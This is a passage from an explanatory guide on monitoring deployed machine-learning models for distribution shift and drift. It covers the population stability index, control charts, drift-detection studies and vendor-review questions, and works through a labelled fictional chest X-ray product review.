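In the earlier flu example, accuracy fell from 70% to 50% when malaria became the main cause of fever. Monitoring the model's outputs would have been no better than monitoring its inputs for detecting this drop, because the model still labelled the same number of patients as having flu.

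Something similar could happen to a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will die. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* pointed out in 2022 that a model trained on patient data from before vaccination would dangerously overestimate the risk of death once most people were vaccinated. If the model doesn't receive patients' vaccination status, its inputs could look much as they did before.

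Monitoring inputs and outputs is still worthwhile because some failures show up there first. When a software update led a breast-screening system to recall three times as many women, a daily count of recalls could have revealed the problem long before anyone knew which women had cancer.

### The population stability index

A lender may wait years to learn who repays, so banks often watch whether their borrowers still resemble the ones behind the model. The usual measure is the population stability index, which compares how cases are spread over a few bins, such as bands of risk:

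Index = sum over all bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a lender's model used to place 50% of applicants in the low-risk band, 30% in the medium band and 20% in the high band. This year the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%.

| Risk band | Old share | New share | New minus old | ln(new / old) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
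| Medium | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0.139 |

The products add up to an index of 0.24. Shrinking and growing bands both raise the index, so changes in different bands can't cancel out.

By custom, an index below 0.10 requires no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 requires an investigation, and one above 0.25 may require rebuilding the model. The lender should therefore investigate. But if it had only 100 applicants this year and one more of them had been in the high band instead of the low one, the index would be 0.27, and the model might need rebuilding under the same rule.

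*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these cut-offs to an example that Lewis, a credit-scoring author, gave in 1994. Lewis didn't connect them to any particular size of shift or allow for the number of cases. The number of cases matters because, even when nothing has changed, chance produces an average index of about (number of bins − 1) / (number of cases). With ten bins and 50 cases, this average is 0.18, which is high enough to prompt an investigation under these cut-offs.

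In a simulation with ten equal bins, Potgieter and colleagues counted how often the index reached 0.25:

| Cases | No shift | Moderate shift (true index 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25% |
| 200 | Almost never | 4% |
| 500 | Almost never | 0.03% |

With 50 cases, the rule would trigger a needless rebuild about a quarter of the time. The researchers also treat the bottom right figure as a failure, because the rule almost never triggers a rebuild after a moderate shift when there are plenty of cases. This criticism is weaker, because the true index was 0.10 and a large sample will usually give a value close to that, where the custom is to do nothing or investigate. Whether a moderate shift justifies a rebuild depends on how it affects the model's predictions, which the index doesn't measure.

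In their own method, the organisation first decides how large a shift it can tolerate, such as five percentage points in any risk band. The method then gives a cut-off adjusted for the number of cases and bands. A committee without statisticians can discuss a shift of five percentage points more easily than an index of 0.25.

The index has other limits. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) notes that it becomes infinite if a category contains cases in one period and none in the other, so software has to merge or skip such categories. Analysts also usually calculate it for one input at a time. Suppose a lender's self-employed applicants used to be mostly over 40 and are now mostly under 40, while the overall shares of self-employed people and of people over 40 stay the same. The index is then zero for both inputs, even though the applicants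 are different.

### Control charts

Factories have long used control charts to decide when a machine needs attention. Each chart plots a measurement over time, with limits that show how much it normally varies by chance. Staff investigate when a point falls outside the limits.

Suppose a screening service reads 400 scans a week and its model normally flags 10% of them, or 40. Chance typically moves the weekly count up or down by about 6 (the standard deviation). A common choice is to set the limits three standard deviations from 40, here at 22 and 58. If a new scanner pushes the count to 70, the chart shows it in the first week. But if the count settles around 46, it may stay inside the limits for months.

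A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is better at finding small, lasting changes because it adds up each week's difference from the expected count. An excess of 6 flagged scans a week becomes 60 after ten weeks. Chance alone would typically move a ten-week total by about 19, so an excess of 60 is just over three times the normal variation and worth investigating.

A control chart compares a model's current performance with its past performance, so it can't reveal that the model was poor from the start. Epic's first sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63 at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. A chart that began then would have shown no problem as long as the AUC stayed near 0.63. The organisation needs to validate the model locally before launch to find out whether it performs well enough.

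### How many cases need checking?

When staff check a random sample of the model's answers, the 95% margin of error for the accuracy is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of cases)

At 90% accuracy and 100 cases, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.03, or about 6 percentage points either way. A hospital that checks 100 cases and finds 86 correct answers can't tell whether the model has got worse or the sample was unlucky. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The margin is about 3 points with 400 cases and about 2 with 900.

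Measuring sensitivity takes even more cases because only patients who have the condition count towards it. If 10% of patients have sepsis, a random sample of 100 includes about ten with the condition. At a sensitivity of 80%, the margin of error is roughly 25 percentage points either way. To base the figure on 100 patients with sepsis, staff would have to check about 1,000 patients, unless the records already show who had it.

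The same problem limits what a hospital can learn about smaller groups of patients. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 article on evaluating clinical AI, warns that steady overall figures can hide drift in vulnerable groups. If a group makes up a tenth of the patients, a random sample of 100 cases will include only about ten from that group. Staff can check extra cases from such a group, but they have to know in advance which group to worry about.

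### Does a shift mean that the model is failing?

Two studies from the Toronto area tested whether software could detect shifts without access to the correct answers. They shared three researchers and some hospitals, so they aren't fully independent.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, before and after COVID-19 arrived. A neural network checked each X-ray for 14 findings. The researchers tracked its average AUC across the findings and ran software that compared recent images and outputs with earlier ones.

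The AUC hardly changed during the first wave of the pandemic, but the software detected, with a delay, one shift when COVID-19 arrived and another when the wave ended. Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor proxy for data drift, and that hospitals should monitor the data as well.

For a reviewer, the more useful lesson may be that data drift is a poor proxy for performance. If the network still ranked patients as well as before for all 14 findings, the shift may have been harmless for those uses. But the AUC covered only those findings, so a network not trained to recognize COVID-19 could label a COVID-19 patient's lungs as normal without lowering its AUC.

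The average also hid changes for individual findings. When the simulated patient mix shifted towards one hospital site, the overall measures changed by less than 3%, but the results for individual findings changed more. A single average for 14 findings is therefore weak evidence that all 14 are stable.

The software was also much more sensitive to some shifts than to others. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but missed increases in patients aged 65 or over until they reached 30%, and the researchers couldn't explain why. With 4,000 images, it detected a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500 it missed every increase the researchers tried. A large radiology department may take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months.

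The other study, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), looked for harmful shifts in the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020. The researchers' model estimated each patient's risk of dying in hospital within two weeks, and their software compared the pattern of the model's outputs between groups of patients or between periods.

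| Change | Did the software detect a shift? |
|---|---|
| From academic to community hospitals | No |
| From community to academic hospitals | Yes |
| More sensitive version of a heart test (troponin) at two hospitals | No |
| Different numbers of two other blood tests at one hospital | Yes |
| COVID-19, whole period combined | No |
| COVID-19, 14 days at a time | Yes, in April 2020 |

The COVID-19 rows show the trade-off in choosing a time window. Combining several months gives the software more cases but can hide a change that lasts a few weeks. A 14-day window can isolate April 2020 but contains fewer patients, so it's more likely to miss a small change.

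The change in blood tests for BNP, used to look for heart failure, and D-dimer, used to look for blood clots, made the model's predictions worse for some patients. After the number of tests changed, the AUC for patients with respiratory diseases fell by 0.12. After the BNP change, the AUC for patients with diseases of the nervous system fell by 0.26. The new troponin test may have changed the model's scores too little to detect.

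Although the software detected the shifts without data on who had died, the researchers needed that data to establish which shifts were harmful. Updating the model after an alarm significantly improved its performance during the pandemic, but retraining also requires known outcomes. A hospital can use monitoring without outcomes to decide when to check a model more closely, but it still needs outcomes for the check itself.

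Kore and colleagues suggest that when correct answers are expensive, a hospital can let an alarm about the data trigger a check of a sample of cases, so that it pays experts for answers mainly when something has changed. A failure like the malaria one sets off no alarm, so the hospital would still need to check some cases at regular intervals. The sample also has to reflect the hospital's current patients. If staff keep choosing cases to match last year's mix, they may check few of the patients who caused the shift.

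### False alarms

If a hospital tests 20 inputs every week and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each test, it will get about one false alarm a week even if nothing changes. Lowering the chance to 0.1% would cut this to about one a year, but the software would take longer to detect a real change and would miss more of the small ones.

Many alarms will also be correct but unimportant. Some reflect only a seasonal change, and a test with enough cases will detect even a tiny difference. Better statistics won't remove these alarms because the shift is real, so someone who knows the clinic has to judge whether it matters.

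If most alarms require no action, staff start to ignore them. A hospital can reduce the number of alarms by watching the few inputs the model relies on most and by waiting for a second signal before acting. Waiting is safer with a model that sorts routine letters than with one that warns of sepsis, where a week's delay could harm patients.

### A trial run at two NHS trusts

The most recent of the medical studies, *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026), monitored the staff as well as the model. It tested a monitoring platform at two trusts, which run hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. The platform processes X-rays inside each hospital and sends only summaries to a shared dashboard. The researchers ran 898 old chest X-rays through it at one site and 564 at the other, using two commercial AI products. Some of the researchers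 work for Newton's Tree, the company behind the platform.

At the first site, the platform marked 78 of the 898 scans as unusual. Most of these had quality problems, such as a badly positioned patient, which staff could often correct. The number means little, because the researchers derived the cut-off from the most unusual tenth of the same scans, so the method would have marked nearly 10% of them however good the images were.

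To monitor outputs, the platform kept a CUSUM chart for each finding, adjusted for patients' age and sex. The charts were designed to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that a product would report the finding. Most stayed within their limits, but the charts for three findings from one product and one from the other did not. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the researchers didn't adjust for using many charts at once. With 20 findings and separate charts for increases and decreases, a hospital should expect about two false alarms even if nothing has changed. Luis and colleagues accept that some of their signals may be due to chance.

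Four readers at each site also accepted or rejected the products' results in ten sessions over three months. At the first site, the readers' agreement with the products stayed about the same. At the second, it rose from about 71% in the first session to about 83% in the last, according to the researchers' statistical model, although no individual reader's chart crossed its limits. The readers may have learned when to trust the products, or they may have stopped checking as carefully. The study didn't have the correct diagnoses, so it can't show which happened.

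The results for inputs and outputs come from only one site because the platform kept raw data for 30 days, and the researchers tried to extract the second site's data after that. A hospital investigating an incident from two months earlier could have the same problem.

The study shows that hospitals can run this kind of monitoring on products from different vendors and see results on the dashboard in about 20 seconds. But the researchers didn't deliberately introduce known faults or test what staff would do after an alarm, so nobody yet knows how many real failures the platform would catch or whether catching them would help patients.

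### When the model affects the answers used to check it

Even results against ground truth can mislead when the model has influenced the ground truth. For example, a sepsis alert that prompts successful treatment can be recorded as a false alarm. A model can also influence radiologists' verdicts, as the rising agreement at the second NHS site suggests. If a hospital had treated those verdicts as the correct answers, and the radiologists had seen the model's output first, the model's measured accuracy would have risen by about 12 points without the model getting any better. Asking some radiologists to judge cases before they see the output avoids this, but takes extra work.

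Follow-up testing can hide the cases a model misses if only the people it flags are tested. Suppose a model screens 1,000 people, of whom 20 have a disease, and correctly flags 18 of the 20. If the hospital gives a definitive test only to the people flagged, it will confirm those 18 cases and not learn about the other two. The model's sensitivity, the share of cases it catches, will appear to be 100% when it is really 90%.

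Now suppose a new scanner cuts the number of ill people the model flags from 18 to about 10 (a sensitivity of 50%). The hospital still knows of no cases that the model missed. The drop might make someone suspicious, but it could equally mean that the disease has become rarer.

The direct remedy is to give the definitive test to a random sample of the people the model didn't flag. If ten of 892 unflagged people are ill, a sample of 100 will contain about one ill person on average, but about 30% of such samples will contain none. For a rare disease, the hospital may have to combine samples collected over a long period or from several hospitals. Some of the missed patients will also return with symptoms, and linking their diagnoses to the original scans would give the hospital more evidence, though it would come late.

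Ground truth can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Hospitals sometimes use language software to extract diagnoses from doctors' notes, then treat those diagnoses as the correct answers when checking a model. Kore and colleagues mention research that found more negative language in notes about obese patients. If the software reads such notes less accurately, an increase in obese patients could make the model look worse or better than it is.

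### Who does the monitoring?

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report on the state of practice based on a review of 87 papers and three workshops. The workshops, held in spring 2025, had more than 250 participants from government, universities and companies. Participants said that monitoring lacks trusted standards and good ground truth to check results against. They also hadn't settled how to set a baseline or how large a departure from it should trigger action. One said that it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and several asked who should do the monitoring.

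The report collects opinions, so it doesn't show how many organisations monitor badly. It focuses on generative AI, such as chatbots, but most of these complaints apply equally to a model that reads X-rays.

In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 sources, including academic papers and monitoring vendors' websites, for evidence that monitoring works. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation of it, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine reported tests in live use. Almost all of those 45 came from outside the academic literature. A tool without a published evaluation may still work well, but a buyer has little evidence of that beyond the maker's claims.

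Only two of the 94 sources directly monitored concept drift, a change in the link between input and answer, even though it is the change that other checks most easily miss. Many more sources track predictive performance, which also falls when that link changes, so they can detect concept drift if correct answers are available. But 15 sources reported that correct answers came late, never came or changed because staff had acted on the model's output.

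The most common difficulty, mentioned by 31 sources, was finding out why something changed. Another 30 mentioned gaps in skills or unclear responsibility. Software now does most of the detecting and alerting, but people still have to choose what to watch, set the limits and investigate. A small hospital that buys a monitoring tool may therefore get alarms that no one there can interpret.

Responsibility is hard to assign partly because the necessary information is held in different places. A vendor may know when it updated the software, while the hospital knows which patients turned out to be ill. Neither can work out alone that the update made the model worse. A vendor that monitors the model across all its customers has more cases than any one of them, but a failure at one small hospital may not show up in the overall average.

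Products built on language models are even harder to monitor, because people often disagree about what counts as a correct answer to an open question. Many monitoring tools use a second language model to judge the answers, which is cheap enough to do for every conversation. Naveed and colleagues found that most of the evidence for monitoring generative AI comes from vendors' claims and other non-academic material. A participant in the NIST workshops warned that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they're unhappy. Complaints can still reveal a fault, as they did with Claude Code, but the number of complaints is a poor estimate of how often the product is wrong.

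Participants in the NIST workshops also said it was unclear what organisations planned to do once they detected a problem. At a hospital, somebody has to receive the alarm, arrange for staff to check a sample of cases, and have the authority to pause the model during the check. If the only person with that authority works for the vendor, the hospital may have to keep using a model that its own monitoring suggests is failing.

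## Which questions should a reviewer put to developers and vendors, and what is a good answer?

Before an organisation buys a model, a reviewer can raise many of the problems that monitoring would otherwise uncover late, such as an alarm that nobody at the hospital has the authority to act on. A reviewer can ask the ten questions below without training in machine learning, and can judge most of the answers without it too, because a good answer contains a number, a date or a name that somebody can check.

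### Questions about the evidence so far

| Question | Strong answer | Weak answer | Document to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Where, when and from whom did the training cases come, and how do ours differ? | Sites, dates, machines and share of positive cases, next to the buyer's own figures | "A large and diverse dataset" | Summary of the data by site and year |
| 2. How did the model do at a site and in a period that played no part in development, at the threshold we would use? | Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value, with the number of cases | A single accuracy figure or AUC from internal testing | Full report of the external test |
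| 3. How do the results vary by patient group, site and device? | A table with the number of cases in every row, including the bad rows | "We found no significant differences" | That table |
| 4. What else could the model be using, and which test ruled it out? | A list of suspects, with a test that removed or balanced each one | Heat maps of a few well-chosen cases | Report of those tests |

To compare the training cases with its own, a buyer has to know its patients' ages, how common the condition is among them and which machines it uses. This comparison is the minimum for a hospital that can't run a proper test on its own data, according to *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. If the cases are similar, the hospital can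 rely on the published results with some confidence. A children's hospital considering a product tested only on adults should proceed with great caution, if at all.

Some gap between the data developers have and the data they need is normal. *What Managers Should Ask About AI Models and Data Sets* (Hoerl and Redman, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2023) advises managers to be very suspicious of developers who report none.

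A test at another site and in another period matters because held-back cases share the peculiarities of the training data. The buyer also needs results at the threshold it will use, since an AUC doesn't show how many alerts staff will receive. A vendor that kept the scores from its test can work out the results for any threshold in minutes. Common faults in vendors' evidence, according to Brady and colleagues, are giving one summary figure for accuracy without a range and showing the product's best diagnoses without its errors.

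Reviewers can easily overlook the number of cases in each group. A vendor that found "no significant difference" between men and women may have tested 900 men and 30 women. With so few women, only a very large difference would have been statistically significant.

Vendors will probably find the question about other signals the hardest. Many will send heat maps, which have seldom helped people find a shortcut that nobody had already named. A strong answer may well describe a shortcut that the developer found and fixed. This is better evidence than a claim that there were none, because it shows that somebody looked for shortcuts.

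### Questions about use at the buyer's own site

| Question | Strong answer | Weak answer | Document to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5. What does the model do with unfamiliar input? | It rejects the input or passes it to a person, and the vendor knows how often | "It works on all images" | List of unsuitable inputs, with test results |
| 6. Which changes to our equipment, software or habits would break it? | Specific changes, with a check to run after each | "The model is robust" | List of the inputs and settings it depends on |
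| 7. Which outcomes will somebody check after launch, how soon, and who will do it? | A named outcome, delay, sample size and person | "We monitor continuously" | Monitoring plan and a recent report from another customer |
| 8. What result would pause its use? | A figure, and the name of someone who can switch the model off | "We would discuss it" | Written procedure for a pause |
| 9. How do you announce, test and reverse updates? | Advance notice, both versions run on the same cases, and a way back | "You always get the latest version" | History of versions, with test results |
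| 10. Where has it failed before? | A particular failure, how it came to light and what changed | "Nowhere" | Incident log and a former customer's contact details |

A model usually gives a score to any input in the right format, even an unsuitable one. Sacramento County's *AI FactSheet*, a form for vendors to fill in, includes questions about how the system handles outliers and the conditions in which it performs best. A reviewer without specialist knowledge can also test the product with an unsuitable input. If it gives an X-ray of a knee a 12% risk of pneumonia, it doesn't check whether its inputs are suitable.

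Changes outside the software, such as new medical tests, new diagnostic definitions or shifts in patients' behaviour, can make a model fail. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of troponin, a protein doctors measure when they suspect a heart attack. Older tests were positive almost only after a heart attack, but newer, more sensitive ones can be positive for other reasons, so a model trained on the old tests needs updating. The standard US manual of psychiatric diagnoses merged Asperger syndrome and related conditions into autism spectrum disorder, which changed what "autism" means in medical records. Publicity about the actress Angelina Jolie led more people to refer themselves for genetic testing for breast cancer, and people who seek testing because of publicity tend to have fewer symptoms or none.

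Vendors can't foresee every change that could affect their model, but they should know which inputs it depends on. The buyer's staff can then work out which planned changes would affect those inputs.

"Your staff will notice" is a poor answer to the question about outcomes. Brady and colleagues cite a survey of European radiologists in which a large majority didn't regularly check the diagnostic accuracy of their AI tools. Before launch, the buyer should also choose the rule for pausing the tool, when nobody has a disappointing result to defend. Brady and colleagues recommend that the plan cover how the department will work during an investigation.

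Updates need their own test because one that improves average performance across all customers may not improve it at a particular customer. Brady and colleagues describe a commercial breast-screening product that recalled a substantially different share of women after an update, so the threshold needed resetting. One precaution they mention is to keep a fixed set of difficult cases with known answers and run the model on it regularly. This can reveal a change in the model but not a change in the patients, because the test cases stay the same.

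Hoerl and Redman want developers to name the three most likely ways their model could fail in use and say what they have done about each. They borrow the idea from engineers, who list possible failures before they build something. A reviewer should also ask where the model has already failed, since a developer can list possible failures without having investigated any. A product with many customers has almost certainly failed somewhere, so an answer of "nowhere" probably means that nobody looked or that the vendor won't tell.

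### A chest X-ray product under review

The hospital, product and figures in this example are fictional, but the setting is real. *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics* reports that NHS England is funding 12 networks of hospitals to introduce AI for chest imaging, and describes the evidence on how such tools work in practice as limited.

Suppose a hospital takes chest X-rays of 20,000 patients a year for family doctors. About 200 of these patients have undiagnosed lung cancer. Radiologists read every image, but results can take two weeks. A vendor offers a product that flags suspicious images so that a radiologist can read them the same day. According to its brochure, the product has an AUC of 0.95 and half of its alerts are correct.

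The vendor replies that it trained the model on a large, diverse, international collection. The committee asks again for sites and dates, and receives a one-page summary. According to the summary, the images with cancer came from two specialist cancer centres, and those without it came from health checks on employees. A radiographer on the committee points out that the two groups would differ in age, imaging machines and much else, so the model could have learned many things besides what a tumour looks like.

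The external test is more useful. It used 2,000 images from a university hospital that had supplied no training data, and 200 of them showed cancer. At the proposed threshold, the product flagged 170 of the 200 cancers (85%) and 180 of the 1,800 other images (10%), so 49% of its alerts were correct. The brochure was accurate, but one in ten of the test patients had cancer, compared with one in 100 at the buyer's hospital. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same there, the product would give 170 correct alerts a year and 1,980 false ones, so about 8% of its alerts would be correct.

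The committee then asks for results by scanner, because a third of its own X-rays come from a second manufacturer's machines. Only 12 of the 200 cancers in the test were on images from those machines, and the product flagged eight of those 12. With so few cases, its true sensitivity on those machines could plausibly be from about 39% to 86%.

When the committee asks what else the model could be using, the vendor sends six heat maps, each with a tumour highlighted. A nurse from the chest clinic asks how many of the 200 patients already knew they had cancer. Many patients on chemotherapy have a port, a small device under the skin of the chest through which staff give the drugs. A port shows up clearly on an X-ray, so the model could be using it, and the vendor counts how many of the 200 patients have one.

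| Test patients with cancer | Number | Flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a port | 80 | 78 | 98% |
| Without a port | 120 | 92 | 77% |
| All | 200 | 170 | 85% |

The gap doesn't prove that the model uses the port, since patients already in treatment may have larger tumours. The committee therefore asks the vendor to edit the port out of the 80 images and run them again. For comparison, the vendor also runs the images with the port left in and a patch of the same size edited out elsewhere. The product flags 60 of the 80 images without the port and 77 of those without the other patch, so the port was evidently raising the scores.

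Almost none of the hospital's undiagnosed patients would have a port, so 77% is a better guide than 85%. The hospital can therefore expect the product to flag about 153 cancers a year rather than 170. Other shortcuts may remain, because the training images with and without cancer still came from different places.

The other six questions take less time.

| Subject | Vendor's first reply | Follow-up question | Result |
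|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | The product rejects unsuitable images | Can we try 20 awkward ones? | It rejects side views but scores children's X-rays, so the hospital will filter those out |
| Upstream changes | New scanners may affect it | What about new software on the old scanners? | The vendor doesn't know, so the hospital will retest after any such change |
| Outcomes | A dashboard counts the alerts | Who will look for missed cancers? | The hospital's audit lead, using radiologists' reports each month and cancer diagnoses each year |
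| Pause | The vendor has no fixed limit | How many alerts a week should we expect? | About 41, so the hospital will pause the product if there are fewer than 22 or more than 60 |
| Updates | They install themselves overnight | Can we hold one back? | Yes, for 60 days, while the hospital runs both versions on the same images |
| Past failures | There have been none | Which customers have stopped using it? | One, where scars from old tuberculosis set off many false alarms |

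The limits of 22 and 60 come from a control chart, but a weekly count can't show whether the product is missing cancers. The committee therefore adds a second rule that the hospital will also pause the product if the product misses 20 or more of any 50 consecutive cancers. About 12 misses would be normal.

Brady and colleagues suggest judging an error by how often it occurs, whether anyone will notice it, whether they can correct it, and what harm it does if nobody corrects it. At this hospital, the product misses cancer in about 47 patients a year, but a radiologist will still read their images and can find the cancer. These patients could get their results later than they do now if staff keep reading flagged images first. A false alarm takes a radiologist a few minutes.

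The committee decides to test the product locally. Staff will run it on X-rays from two years ago, since doctors will by now have diagnosed most of the cancers visible then. They'll use all 200 images with cancer and a random 1,000 of the others, with extra attention to patients who have had tuberculosis, which used to be common in the district. The 95% margin of error for sensitivity will be about 6 percentage points overall and 10 points for the second manufacturer's machines.

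Before anyone sees the results, the committee writes down what it will accept. The product has to flag at least 140 of the 200 cancers, at least 60% of the cancers on the second manufacturer's images, and no more than 12% of the images without cancer. If it fails on any of these, the hospital won't buy it.

The committee could reasonably have approved the tool without a local test if the vendor had already shown good results on both manufacturers' machines, in undiagnosed patients, at a similar hospital. It would have refused at once if the vendor had declined to investigate the port or to allow a local test. It would also have refused a version that cleared X-rays without a radiologist, because nobody would have looked at the images of the 47 patients.

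### What the published lists leave out

Finlayson and colleagues' checklist, first published in 2021, is the most thorough on the changes around a medical model that can cause distribution shift and drift. It groups them into technology, population and setting, and behaviour. For each change, it gives a real example, a task for the hospital's governance committee, things for clinicians to report, and possible remedies.

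Shortcuts appear in the checklist only as examples. For instance, the hip-fracture model that used details of the scanner appears as a reason to look out for new scanners. A committee could work through every item without asking the developer to test which signals the model uses today. Finlayson and colleagues are also optimistic about vendors, who they say commonly provide updated figures for local performance.

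The Australian government's *Questions to ask AI suppliers*, from May 2026, is for organisations in any field. Its 46 questions are in nine groups, each with advice on what to look for in the answers and what to get in writing. The guide tells buyers to look for "evidence of testing, not just assurances". It covers drift well, with five questions about testing and performance, including how the supplier would detect a decline in performance and whether the buyer can test changes before they take effect.

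The guide is weaker on distribution shift. Its closest question is whether the training data is relevant to the buyer's industry and task. The vendor in the chest X-ray example could truthfully have answered yes, although its images came from cancer centres and employees' health checks. The guide has no question about shortcuts. It does include one about how to understand why the system produced a particular output, but the vendor's explanations may not expose a shortcut.

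The radiology societies' statement covers distribution shift and drift well. Brady and colleagues recommend comparing local data with the test data, testing the product locally, and evaluating it again at least once a year. They also consider positive and negative predictive values more relevant to radiologists than the AUC. But they don't suggest a test for shortcuts in their main text, and two of their suggestions could make shortcuts harder to find.

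The first is to collect "WOW cases", in which the product found something impressive, to show users its value. These cases may well persuade radiologists to use a good product, but they don't show how many patients the product missed, and a model that relies on a shortcut can also produce a few of them.

The second is to use a model only where the disease is common, so that a smaller share of its alerts are false. Brady and colleagues give the example of a pneumothorax (air around the lung) model that a hospital could use only for inpatients. The arithmetic is correct, but many inpatients with the condition already have a chest tube, so a model that had learned to detect tubes would appear most accurate among inpatients.

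Hoerl and Redman wrote their six questions for managers who work with their own developers:

1. How and where will people use the model?
2. How will you get training data that suits the problem?
3. What are the history and limits of the data you obtained?
4. How will you check that future data is suitable too?
5. What controls will keep the model accurate on future data?
6. What are the three likeliest ways it could fail, and what have you done about them?

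Hoerl and Redman compare training data with future data throughout their list, so it covers distribution shift and drift. They are also unusually clear in rejecting held-back data as a way to check how a model will do on future cases. They mention Amazon's facial recognition system, which was trained on local data although the company meant to use the system more widely.

To avoid shortcuts, Hoerl and Redman advise developers to exclude misleading attributes, such as a US postal code that stands in for race in a credit decision. This works for data in a table, where developers can delete a column. In an X-ray, the scanner's mark is part of the image, so developers can't exclude it unless they know it is there.

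| List | Distribution shift | Drift | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finlayson and colleagues | Covered | Covered | Examples, but no test |
| *Questions to ask AI suppliers* | Partly covered | Covered | Missing |
| Brady and colleagues | Covered | Covered | No test in the main text |
| Hoerl and Redman | Covered | Covered | Partly covered, for data in tables |

Shorter lists of questions tend to leave out more. The National IPR Center and Michigan State University's *Sample Questions for Potential Artificial Intelligence Partners and Vendors*, a one-page American list for brand owners, includes questions about where training data comes from and how often the vendor updates it, but none about whether the data resembles the buyer's cases.

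A reviewer who uses any of these lists should therefore also ask what else the model could be using. The omission is understandable because shift and drift have outward signs, such as a new scanner or a new year, while a shortcut stays hidden in the model until somebody tests for it.

### What staff should report

The people who use a model every day can often see a change before any figures do. Finlayson and colleagues list what frontline clinicians should report to the committee, and most of it applies outside hospitals too:

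- a new device, or a new way of taking a measurement or an image
- a new form or template in the records, which the IT department may not know about
- information that ends up in the wrong field after a software update
- scores that look wrong for one group of patients, or that make less sense in one setting than in another
- risks that have begun to look too high or too low in general, perhaps because treatment has improved
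- new habits among staff or patients, new names for a condition, or an unexpected event such as an epidemic

Several of these are changes in the work, not mistakes by the model. A radiographer can report that a scanner has new software without knowing whether it affects the model, and the committee can then check a sample of cases before anyone is harmed. Staff who believe they should report only proven errors probably won't mention the software.

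Staff are more likely to report too many alerts than too few. At the University of Michigan, nurses soon reported the extra sepsis alerts of April 2020, but only a formal study revealed the cases that the model had been missing. Staff should therefore also report patients who turned out to have the condition although the model hadn't flagged them. A useful report gives the date, the case and what the staff member expected to see. The committee should reply to each report, because staff will probably stop sending them otherwise.

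Finlayson and colleagues also want clinicians to watch for their own cognitive biases, such as relying too much on the system. This is the weakest item, because people in experiments often followed wrong advice.

### Do question lists catch failures?

No published study appears to have tested whether reviewers with a question list catch more failing models than reviewers without one. In a simple design, researchers could give committees files on several products, some with known defects, and give a randomly chosen half of the committees a question list.

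The closest evidence comes from vendors' written answers to a standard set of questions. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, wrote the *FactSheet for AI Systems*, a form with 23 open questions for vendors. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two researchers scored how much each form disclosed, from 1 (little or nothing) to 3 (substantive).

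Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score for this. But 22 got the lowest score for training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Another had used "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet", which could describe almost any system. Twenty-one forms contained no performance results, although 18 of these named a measure. Some other vendors gave a figure, such as 90% accuracy in internal testing, but didn't describe the cases it was based on.

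The first two of the ten questions cover these subjects, so a reviewer should expect to ask both more than once. The interviews help explain why the answers lacked detail. Several vendors treated the form as a chance to advertise. Some worried that competitors could obtain anything they told a public body, and one described the firm's methods as "our edge". Others had built their product on another company's model and didn't know what data it was trained on. Such a vendor can still test its product on the buyer's cases, so not knowing the training data doesn't excuse a lack of test results.

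The study is limited as evidence about private purchases. The forms were voluntary, and vendors expected them to become public. A vendor might tell a hospital more under a confidentiality agreement, with a sale at stake. The scores also measure how much vendors disclosed, not whether the disclosures were true or the products worked.

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that such forms are useful for starting a conversation but can't support a rigorous technical evaluation. They hypothesize that buyers will also need independent audits, pilot projects or tests. Buyers can still follow up on a vague reply. For example, one vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". A buyer could ask what the human reviewers see and how often they overrule the system.

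The tone of the questions may also affect how openly vendors answer. One public employee said that a vendor had answered openly because it "knew it wasn't a 'gotcha'". If a committee rejects every vendor that admits to a failure, vendors will soon stop admitting to failures.

Good questions are of little use if the reviewers who would ask them never see the purchase. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Dotan and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities and found that purchasing practices shaped by decades-old laws and norms help determine which AI a city buys and who has power over it.

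### When to bring in a specialist

Reviewers can judge many answers themselves. They can see that a table has only 12 cases in one row, or that nobody has the authority to switch the model off. They need help when the answer depends on how somebody carried out or analysed a test.

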